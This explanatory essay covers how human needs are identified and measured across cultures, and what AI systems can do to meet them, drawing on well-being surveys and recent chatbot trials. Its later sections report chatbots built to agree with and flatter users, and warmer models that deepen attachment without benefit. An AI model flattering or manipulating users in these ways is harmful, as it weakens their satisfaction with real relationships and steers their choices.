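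Adaptation can also hide a need in the statistics. Suppose half of a country's people lack something, and this at first lowers their ladder answers by one step. If the standard deviation is 2 steps, having it would correlate at 0.25 with life evaluation. If those people then lower their expectations and regain four-fifths of the lost step, the gap shrinks to 0.2 of a step and the correlation to 0.05, which is small enough for a survey to miss.

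Adaptation makes surveys less sensitive to deprivation, especially when people have never known anything else, but their answers still have some value. Gough goes too far in arguing that adaptation, together with cultural habits such as modesty, "fatally" undermines happiness as a way to compare well-being across cultures. Syrians did not adapt fully to war, since their average ladder answer in 2015 was still far below its pre-war level. Migrants' answers also move most of the way towards those of their new neighbours.

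A separate question is whether happiness is the right goal. In *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference*, Dolan (2025) reports on research suggesting that the wish to be as happy as possible is largely confined to rich Western societies. People elsewhere can still say accurately how satisfied they are. But if they would give up some happiness to fulfil a duty to their parents, a list based only on what raises happiness could leave out things they have good reason to care about.

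### How well-being data can correct a list

Theorists can overlook needs, and well-being data can help to find them. Doyal and Gough derive eleven more specific needs from health and autonomy, including housing, health care, economic security and education, but not respect. Yet respect was one of the best predictors of positive feelings in the Gallup data. That doesn't prove that people need it, but it is a reason to check whether people who are regularly humiliated suffer lasting harm.

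Martela and Ryan point out that people's answers to well-being questions also reflect conditions that economic figures miss, such as noise, clean air and access to nature. Of the five lists, only Nussbaum's includes contact with nature. If people who lose access to green space become less satisfied, or sleep and recover from illness less well, the other theorists would have reason to add contact with nature to their lists.

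Researchers should interpret weak correlations more cautiously than strong ones. Before removing safety from a list, for example, they should check for gaps in the questions and the sample, and find out whether people in danger had come to accept it as normal. There would be strong reason to doubt a candidate need if people who clearly lacked it, and knew what they were missing, were as healthy, capable and satisfied as everyone else.

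### Testing the candidates

In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten possible psychological needs. They asked students in the United States and South Korea to describe their most satisfying recent event and rate how much it had involved each need. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem were consistently near the top in both countries, while physical well-being, meaning or self-actualization, popularity and money mattered less. Self-esteem ranked highest among the Americans and relatedness among the South Koreans.

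This method favours needs that make a good day memorable. Few students would describe an evening because they were fed and safe, although hunger or danger would have ruined it. When Sheldon and colleagues asked about unsatisfying events instead, a lack of security became more prominent. The study is therefore good evidence that autonomy, competence and relatedness are needs among students in two countries, but it gives little reason to leave health or safety off the list.

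Self-determination theorists have ruled out beneficence, or doing good for others, as a basic need because frustrating it did not seem to cause harm of its own. Novelty is still a candidate, but it may not be distinct from competence, since people often feel more capable when they learn something new. Researchers could test whether it is distinct by studying new experiences that take no skill, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit or walking home by a different street.

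Meaning is harder to judge. *Assessing basic/fundamental psychological need fulfillment*, a review of need questionnaires, describes one model that counts meaning as a need alongside autonomy, mastery, affiliation and recovery. Martela and Ryan treat a sense of purpose as a separate part of well-being, though they accept that the number of psychological needs is open to debate. They also cite research in which purpose predicted longevity better than life satisfaction did. This could mean that losing one's purpose shortens life, which would be serious harm by any definition, or that people lose their sense of purpose as they become ill.

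### Social motives in 42 countries

*Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) is the widest test of an evolutionary list. It surveyed 15,915 people, some between 2016 and 2019 and others during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "Caring for family members is important to me". The table gives the average ratings for the 32 countries surveyed before the pandemic. The last column comes from ten countries where *Family still matters* (Pick, Ko and colleagues, 2022) also compared the ratings with life satisfaction.

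| Motive | Average | Lowest country | Highest country | Correlation with life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for family | 5.7 | 5.1 (Hong Kong) | 6.4 (Senegal) | 0.11 |
| Getting along in a group | 5.0 | 4.5 (Japan) | 5.5 (Italy and Senegal) | 0.11 |
| Status | 4.6 | 3.8 (Spain) | 5.8 (Senegal) | −0.08 |
| Protection from dangerous people | 4.6 | 3.6 (Germany) | 5.5 (Uganda) | −0.09 |
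| Avoiding disease | 4.0 | 3.2 (Germany) | 5.1 (Senegal) | −0.13 |
| Finding a mate | 3.4 | 2.8 (Czech Republic) | 4.2 (Japan) | −0.23 |

In every country, people cared more about their families than about finding a partner, even though most were young. The wording explains some of the gap. Almost anyone can agree that family matters, but a happily married woman will disagree that she wants to find a new partner soon, however much she values her marriage. But Pick and colleagues report that family also ranked above finding a partner in earlier research where people had to rank the motives, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

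The differences between countries are harder to interpret. Senegal had the highest or joint highest average for four of the six motives, which could partly reflect a habit of agreeing with statements. The samples were small and unrepresentative. Researchers aimed for 200 people per country and often recruited students, so the results provide little evidence about older people or those outside cities. When Pick and colleagues grouped countries with similar priorities, the groups did not follow the usual divide between the West and everyone else. The United States was closest to several Latin American countries, and Senegal and Uganda joined a group with Italy, Spain, Thailand and China.

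These ratings show how much people care about a goal, not how much they need it or whether they have it. People who most wanted a partner were less satisfied with their lives, possibly because many of them were lonely, so the negative correlation is not evidence that partners are unimportant. In the 19 countries surveyed in both periods, concern about disease rose from 4.0 to 4.7 during the pandemic because the threat had grown, although the need for health had not changed. A list of needs based on current worries would therefore change with every epidemic.

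The number of motives also depends on how finely researchers divide them. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* separates attracting partners from both lust and love because answers to questions about flirting and dressing provocatively formed a separate group. Such distinctions may help psychologists explain behaviour, but a list of needs doesn't require an entry for every motive.

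### Needs and satisfiers

Lists can look more different than they are because some name needs and others name satisfiers, the things that meet those needs in a particular place. Max-Neef classes food and shelter as satisfiers of the need for subsistence, while Gallup's researchers call them basic needs. In a critical evaluation of Max-Neef's model, *Contribuciones de Max Neef et al. a la teoría de las necesidades*, Boltvinik (2024) counts the definitions of needs, satisfiers and goods among the model's main contributions.

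Doyal and Gough add a useful level between needs and the ways of meeting them, which covers what every successful way has to provide. The table illustrates this with typical local foods from two of the low-income communities that Galbraith and colleagues studied.

| Level | Farmers in highland Guatemala | People on the Juruá River, Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Health | Health |
| What any diet must provide | Enough energy and nutrients | Enough energy and nutrients |
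| Satisfier | Maize and beans | Fish and cassava |
| Goods | Hoe and griddle | Net and canoe |

The first two rows could hold everywhere, but the last two could not. Companionship also has to be described in general terms to fit all cultures. An elderly widow in one country may live with her son's family and share every meal with them, while a widow elsewhere may live alone, see her daughter on Sundays and play cards with neighbours. Both can have people who care about them and would notice if they fell ill, so a universal list could include "close relationships" but not "living with relatives".

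An item can also be too general. Nobody would deny that people need "a good life", but the phrase does not help us decide who lacks one. An item must be broad enough for different cultures to meet it in their own ways, yet definite enough for an observer to recognise someone whose need is unmet. For marriage, "choosing a spouse without the family's help" is too narrow, because some people gladly accept a match their parents suggest. "Freedom to refuse a marriage" allows both customs, and a woman whose family forces her to marry lacks it.

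People who allow for different satisfiers can still object to some customs. Max-Neef pointed out that some satisfiers meet one need at the expense of others. An overprotective family may keep a daughter safe but leave her little freedom. He also thought that status symbols give people only a false sense of identity. Other satisfiers meet several needs at once. Breastfeeding, for example, gives a baby food, protection and affection.

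Most items on the list also need the word "enough". Gough argues that needs have thresholds, beyond which more food or security no longer improves health and autonomy. Too much can even do harm, as with vitamins A and D. A surplus of one thing also can't make up for a lack of another, since extra schooling won't feed a starving child. For health and autonomy, he would set the standard at the best results any country has achieved or could afford to achieve. For poorer countries, he suggests a more attainable target, the best results among countries with similar resources. In the late 1980s, he and Doyal judged that Costa Rica had the best results among middle-income countries and Sri Lanka the best among poor ones.

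Experts can estimate some of these thresholds, but they often know little about how people live. Gough therefore wants decisions about how a community should meet its needs to draw on both scientific evidence and local experience. For example, a nutritionist can tell parents in a village that their children lack iron, but the parents know which foods they can afford, grow and get their children to eat.

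## Which of these needs can AI systems serve?

AI systems can most easily help with needs that depend on information, practice or encouragement. Food, safety and lasting relationships depend mainly on money, institutions and other people. In most of the longer trials published in 2025 and 2026, people followed advice from chatbots or grew attached to them without clearly becoming happier with their lives or less lonely. Under several proposals, designers would aim to meet needs directly, which requires deciding what to measure.

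### Needs-aware AI

In *Needs and artificial intelligence* (2022), Soheil Human and Ryan Watkins call for "needs-aware" AI, meaning systems whose designers say which needs they intend to meet and check whether those needs are met. They think most current AI is "needs-blind" and meets needs only as a by-product of commercial success. For example, a video service that learns what people click on can serve their wants without anyone checking whether they get enough sleep.

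Like Max-Neef, Human and Watkins separate needs from satisfiers. This matters for an assistant because users usually ask for a satisfier. Someone who asks for a good restaurant may be hungry or hoping to meet people, and the best suggestion depends on which. Human and Watkins warn developers not to assume that people can always tell their needs from their wants or put them into words. Inferring needs from behaviour is also risky. A system might infer that a man who eats out every night has plenty of company, when he eats alone.

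Human and Watkins suggest that developers add tests of necessity and sufficiency to the usual statistical methods, and cite formulas by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but they do not settle on a measure. Suppose 60% of villagers with a close friend are satisfied with their lives, compared with 45% of those without one. Suppose also that friendship causes the whole difference and never makes anyone less satisfied. Of every 60 satisfied villagers with a friend, 45 would have been satisfied anyway, so the friend was necessary for the other 15, or 25%. Of every 55 dissatisfied villagers without a friend, finding one would be sufficient to satisfy 15, or 27%. An assistant could use the 27% to judge how often suggesting a social club might help. But the calculation depends on how much of the difference friendship causes, which researchers rarely know.

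Human and Watkins also worry about manipulation. A company that knows what people need could attach conditions to meeting a need, or persuade them that they need something different. Whoever defines needs gains power, and Human and Watkins compare the danger to letting lawmakers profit from their own laws. A company that diagnoses loneliness and sells artificial companions would have this conflict of interest.

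### Maslow's list as a guide for designers

*On the relevance of Maslow's need theory* (2025), a paper led by the psychologist Christian Montag, proposes Maslow's theory as a guide to creating and governing AI. Summarizing this work, Montag (2025) says AI should address basic needs and help people reach their full potential.

Montag also helped develop a questionnaire on how happy, excited, delighted and satisfied people feel when they use an AI system. People with higher scores tended to trust ChatGPT more. The questionnaire measures enjoyment, so it cannot show whether any of Maslow's needs are better met. A chatbot that flatters its users could score well while leaving them as lonely as before. Montag warns that people who enjoy using AI may rely on it when they should think for themselves.

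### METUX and the six levels of experience

The most detailed proposal is the METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), from *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018). It applies self-determination theory to technology. Under the model, designers should ask how a product affects autonomy, competence and relatedness at six levels. The table applies the model to an invented maths tutor.

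| Level | Question about the tutor |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Did the pupil want to use it, or did the school insist? |
| Interface | Is it easy to control? |
| Task | Do the exercises make the pupil feel capable? |
| Behaviour | Does the pupil feel more capable at maths in general? |
| Life | Does the pupil have enough time for friends and sleep? |
| Society | What happens to other pupils, and to teachers? |

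Peters and colleagues provide questionnaires for the first three levels and for life as a whole, and suggest existing ones for the other levels. The life questionnaire includes the statement "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should". They also advise designers to change features that frustrate a need.

Separating the levels helps identify products that satisfy a need at one level but frustrate it at another. A game can make players feel skilled and free for hours but leave them with less time for their families and less control over their day. Adding social features does not necessarily help with relatedness. A "share" button in a meditation app may lead people to compare themselves with others, which works against the purpose of meditating.

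Peters and colleagues argue that the three needs are safe targets because nobody can feel too willing, too capable or too connected, but this is true only if those feelings are accurate. A pupil who feels excellent at algebra because the tutor solves every equation may feel more capable than is good for her.

The model's widest level is the hardest to measure. For example, self-driving cars could give many passengers more freedom while taking away taxi drivers' livelihoods, and a survey of passengers would miss the harm to drivers. *Optimizing for happiness in EU technology policy* proposes addressing such effects by making happiness a goal of European policy, alongside protecting rights and promoting innovation. It argues that rules can limit only risks that people can define and measure, and that AI's cumulative effects on society are still very uncertain.

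### What an assistant can do by talking

| Need | What an assistant can offer in conversation | What else the need depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Help with a budget or an application for aid | Income, prices and housing |
| Health | Explanations, and questions to ask a doctor | Clinics, medicines and clean water |
| Safety | Warnings, and advice on where to get help | Police, courts and peace |
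| Social support | Attention and comfort at any hour | People who care and can turn up |
| Respect | Polite treatment | How neighbours, employers and officials behave |
| Mastery | Explanations, practice and feedback | Effort, and chances to use the skill |
| Autonomy | Options and the reasons for and against them | Real options, and the freedom to take them |

Conversation can still help with needs it cannot meet by itself. An assistant may tell a woman how to leave a violent husband, but she will be safe only if a shelter has room for her. The same advice is therefore more useful in a city with good public services than in one without them.

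### Food, shelter and health

For basic needs, software may be most useful to the organisations that distribute help. Human and Watkins suggest that organisations could direct resources by measuring needs instead of assuming what poor people need. Suppose a charity can make 1,000 cash payments and its current list sends 600 of them to households short of food. If a model predicts hunger better and raises this to 700, another 100 hungry households get money at no extra cost. Since cash usually makes poor people a little more satisfied with their lives, these households would probably benefit. But most of the benefit would come from the money, and families whom the model wrongly classed as comfortable would need a way to appeal.

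Advice for poor households has a similar limit. An assistant might find a benefit that a family didn't know it could claim, but only if a government offers one. The trials described here measured outcomes such as feelings, confidence and choices, not whether anyone had more to eat. A useful trial would give some poor households an assistant and others the same information on paper, and compare their meals and debts as well as their mood.

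There is more evidence on health advice. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States through Google's health app. Some people used a chatbot designed to prepare them for a medical appointment, and others used one with minimal instructions. Those who used the specialised chatbot more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians also rated its conversations as more comprehensive and about as safe. Because the trial compared two chatbots, it doesn't show whether either prepares people better than a leaflet would. People also gave their answers immediately after the conversation, before they could know how useful the preparation would be.

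*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports another experiment, in which randomly chosen patients were given access to a chatbot. After their appointments, these patients were less satisfied overall than other patients, found communication with their doctors less smooth and were less inclined to follow medical advice. The study found no sign that doctors automatically changed how they practised.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because patients who arrive with more questions may feel confident beforehand and frustrated afterwards. Lower satisfaction also isn't necessarily harmful. A patient who annoys the doctor by declining a drug may be better off if the drug was unnecessary, but may become seriously ill if it was needed. Researchers therefore have to track patients' health as well as their opinions to find out whether a chatbot serves the need for health.

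### Companions and loneliness

Chatbots can relieve loneliness for a short time, but the results of longer trials are less encouraging. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which interacting with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as interacting with another person.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people recruited online who spent at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. People who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. The trial was small, so if the groups were about equal in size, a simple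 comparison could easily miss an effect of less than 0.4 standard deviations. The average effect of cash payments on well-being in poorer countries is a third of that size.

A much larger British trial also found no clear benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal calculations so that it acted warmer and tried harder to build a relationship with some people, and acted colder and more formal with others. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

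At first, people rated the warmer versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet over the weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the warmer versions, while they felt less understood by the AI. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

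Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less. Demand for an AI companion is therefore poor evidence that it meets a need. A company that tracked only how much people wanted to return would count their growing attachment as a success. Many ordinary chatbots may have a milder version of this effect, since the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat on the warm side of the researchers' scale.

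Other evidence is mixed. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness-oriented companion had better emotional and general well-being than students without the app. Some of this gain could come from expecting the app to help, which is why Guingrich and Graziano gave their comparison group an activity too. The review also describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. The human pairs may have had an advantage because they had met briefly beforehand, but meeting in person is also something only a human friend can offer.

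*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicted less interaction with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This could be because chatbots displace friends, but it could also be because people turn to chatbots when their social lives are already shrinking.

AI may serve this need better by helping people support one another. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a 2023 experiment in which volunteers offering peer support wrote more empathetic messages with AI assistance and felt more confident doing so. The person in distress was still talking to another human.

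### Feeling understood, at a cost

A chatbot can improve someone's survey answers about companionship without providing much companionship. A widow who talks to a chatbot every evening may truthfully report that she feels understood. If she breaks her hip, she still has nobody to drive her to hospital. She also lacks the lasting, mutual bond that Baumeister and Leary think people need. A survey that measured only whether people feel understood would record her need as met.

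In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied how this might affect people's other relationships. They instructed one chatbot to agree with users and support their views, and another to stay neutral and present several perspectives.

Researchers first asked 228 people what they wanted from AI and from someone close to them. People wanted practical advice about equally from both, but they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from the person. But when another 391 people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, those who talked to an agreeable one reported more understanding and reassurance, though they rated its practical advice no better. In a third experiment with 592 people, those who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take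 more effort, and felt less need to discuss the problem further.

The main trial lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people in the United States. Those in the chatbot groups discussed personal topics every other day. The table compares people who used the agreeable chatbot with those who used the neutral one.

| Outcome | Agreeable chatbot | Neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact, out of 7 | 5.51 | 5.70 |
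| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot, in points | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The agreeable chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, but lowered their satisfaction with those friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless agreement raises the standard by which people judge human company. In support of this, their statistical model attributed 41% of the drop in satisfaction to the narrower gap between how understood people felt by the chatbot and by their friends and family. This explanation is less certain than the drop because the study randomly assigned the chatbot but not the size of the gap.

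The drop is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the user of the agreeable chatbot would be the less satisfied one in about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the chatbots had the same effect. Users of the agreeable chatbot did not feel significantly less understood by other people, and they did not withdraw from them. The result is evidence that a system can meet people's wish to be understood while somewhat reducing their enjoyment of their relationships, but not that it leaves them without friends.

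Users may still choose such a system. When 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, including one that challenged their views, 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. They were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A company that simply gives users what they choose will tend to build what Human and Watkins call "wants-serving machinery".

### Learning and the loss of skill

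Mastery involves both feeling capable and being capable, and an assistant can affect the two differently. The visit-preparation chatbot raised people's confidence, but the trial did not test whether they then asked better questions. *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) describes a guide to structured conversations with AI that also made users more confident. Confidence may encourage a student to continue, but it doesn't show how much the student can do alone.

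Suppose two pupils use an AI tutor for a month. One asks for hints and finishes each problem herself, while the other copies complete solutions. Both hand in perfect homework, and both may say they feel capable. The second pupil has had almost no practice, so her skill may stay the same or decline. If she later has to calculate a medicine dose without help, her lack of skill could harm her.

Researchers can check whether an AI tutor makes pupils more capable or only makes them feel that way by testing them without it, both straight after the course and some months later. They should compare the results with those of pupils who had ordinary lessons, and ask both groups how capable they feel. If the AI group felt more capable but did worse alone, the tutor would have raised their confidence while weakening their skill. If the group did better on both measures, the tutor would have served the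 need for competence, whether that means feeling capable or being capable.

A good tutor also has to keep the work at the right level. Peters and colleagues describe an experiment with an exercise game that adjusted its difficulty to each player. When the researchers switched this feature off, people enjoyed the game less because the game satisfied their need for competence less well. An AI tutor can adjust a pupil's work in the same way, provided some of it remains difficult.

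People don't always need the skills they lose. Someone who navigates by phone may forget how to read a paper map and never suffer for it. Losing a skill is more dangerous when people need it to notice the system's mistakes or to manage when the system fails.

### Taking personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of people asking a chatbot for help with decisions. In Britain, 2,302 adults talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group discussed hobbies.

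Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 60% of the hobby group. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had greater consequences. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% followed it.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice improved more than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. People who followed either kind of advice may have been more ready to make changes.

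People who follow advice don't necessarily lose autonomy, because they may adopt a suggestion willingly. The trial combined several questionnaires into one well-being score, so it doesn't show whether people felt the decisions were their own. Researchers could ask them directly, then show them the strongest case for a different choice and see whether they change their minds.

Giving the chatbot personal details slightly increased the share of people who followed its advice, from 74% to 78%. It also left people with slightly higher well-being than those who got less personal advice, though no higher than the hobby group. An assistant that knows more about someone can therefore give them more suitable advice, but also has more power to steer them.

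*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated AI advice by having 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had details from a survey, and others had neither. Personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice, but repeated use had a greater effect on how close they felt to the AI and how useful they found it. Asking AI for advice could also affect people's willingness to ask other people. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show how these attitudes would have changed without one.

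### Who took part

The largest of these trials of companionship and personal advice recruited adults in Britain or the United States, and most lasted no more than four weeks. Some samples matched the national population on characteristics such as age, but all participants had to be able to use a chatbot regularly. The trials therefore provide little evidence about children, people who cannot read, or people in poor countries.

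The effects of AI systems could be quite different from country to country. The link between autonomy and well-being varies, so help with personal decisions may matter more in some places than in others. Advice that adds little for a British adult with a doctor and several close friends might help someone who has neither. But the advice might also be worse if the system works poorly in that person's language or suggests a clinic that doesn't exist. A trial in rural Malawi would have to compare the assistant with the help people can get there, such as a visit from a health worker or a talk with a neighbour.
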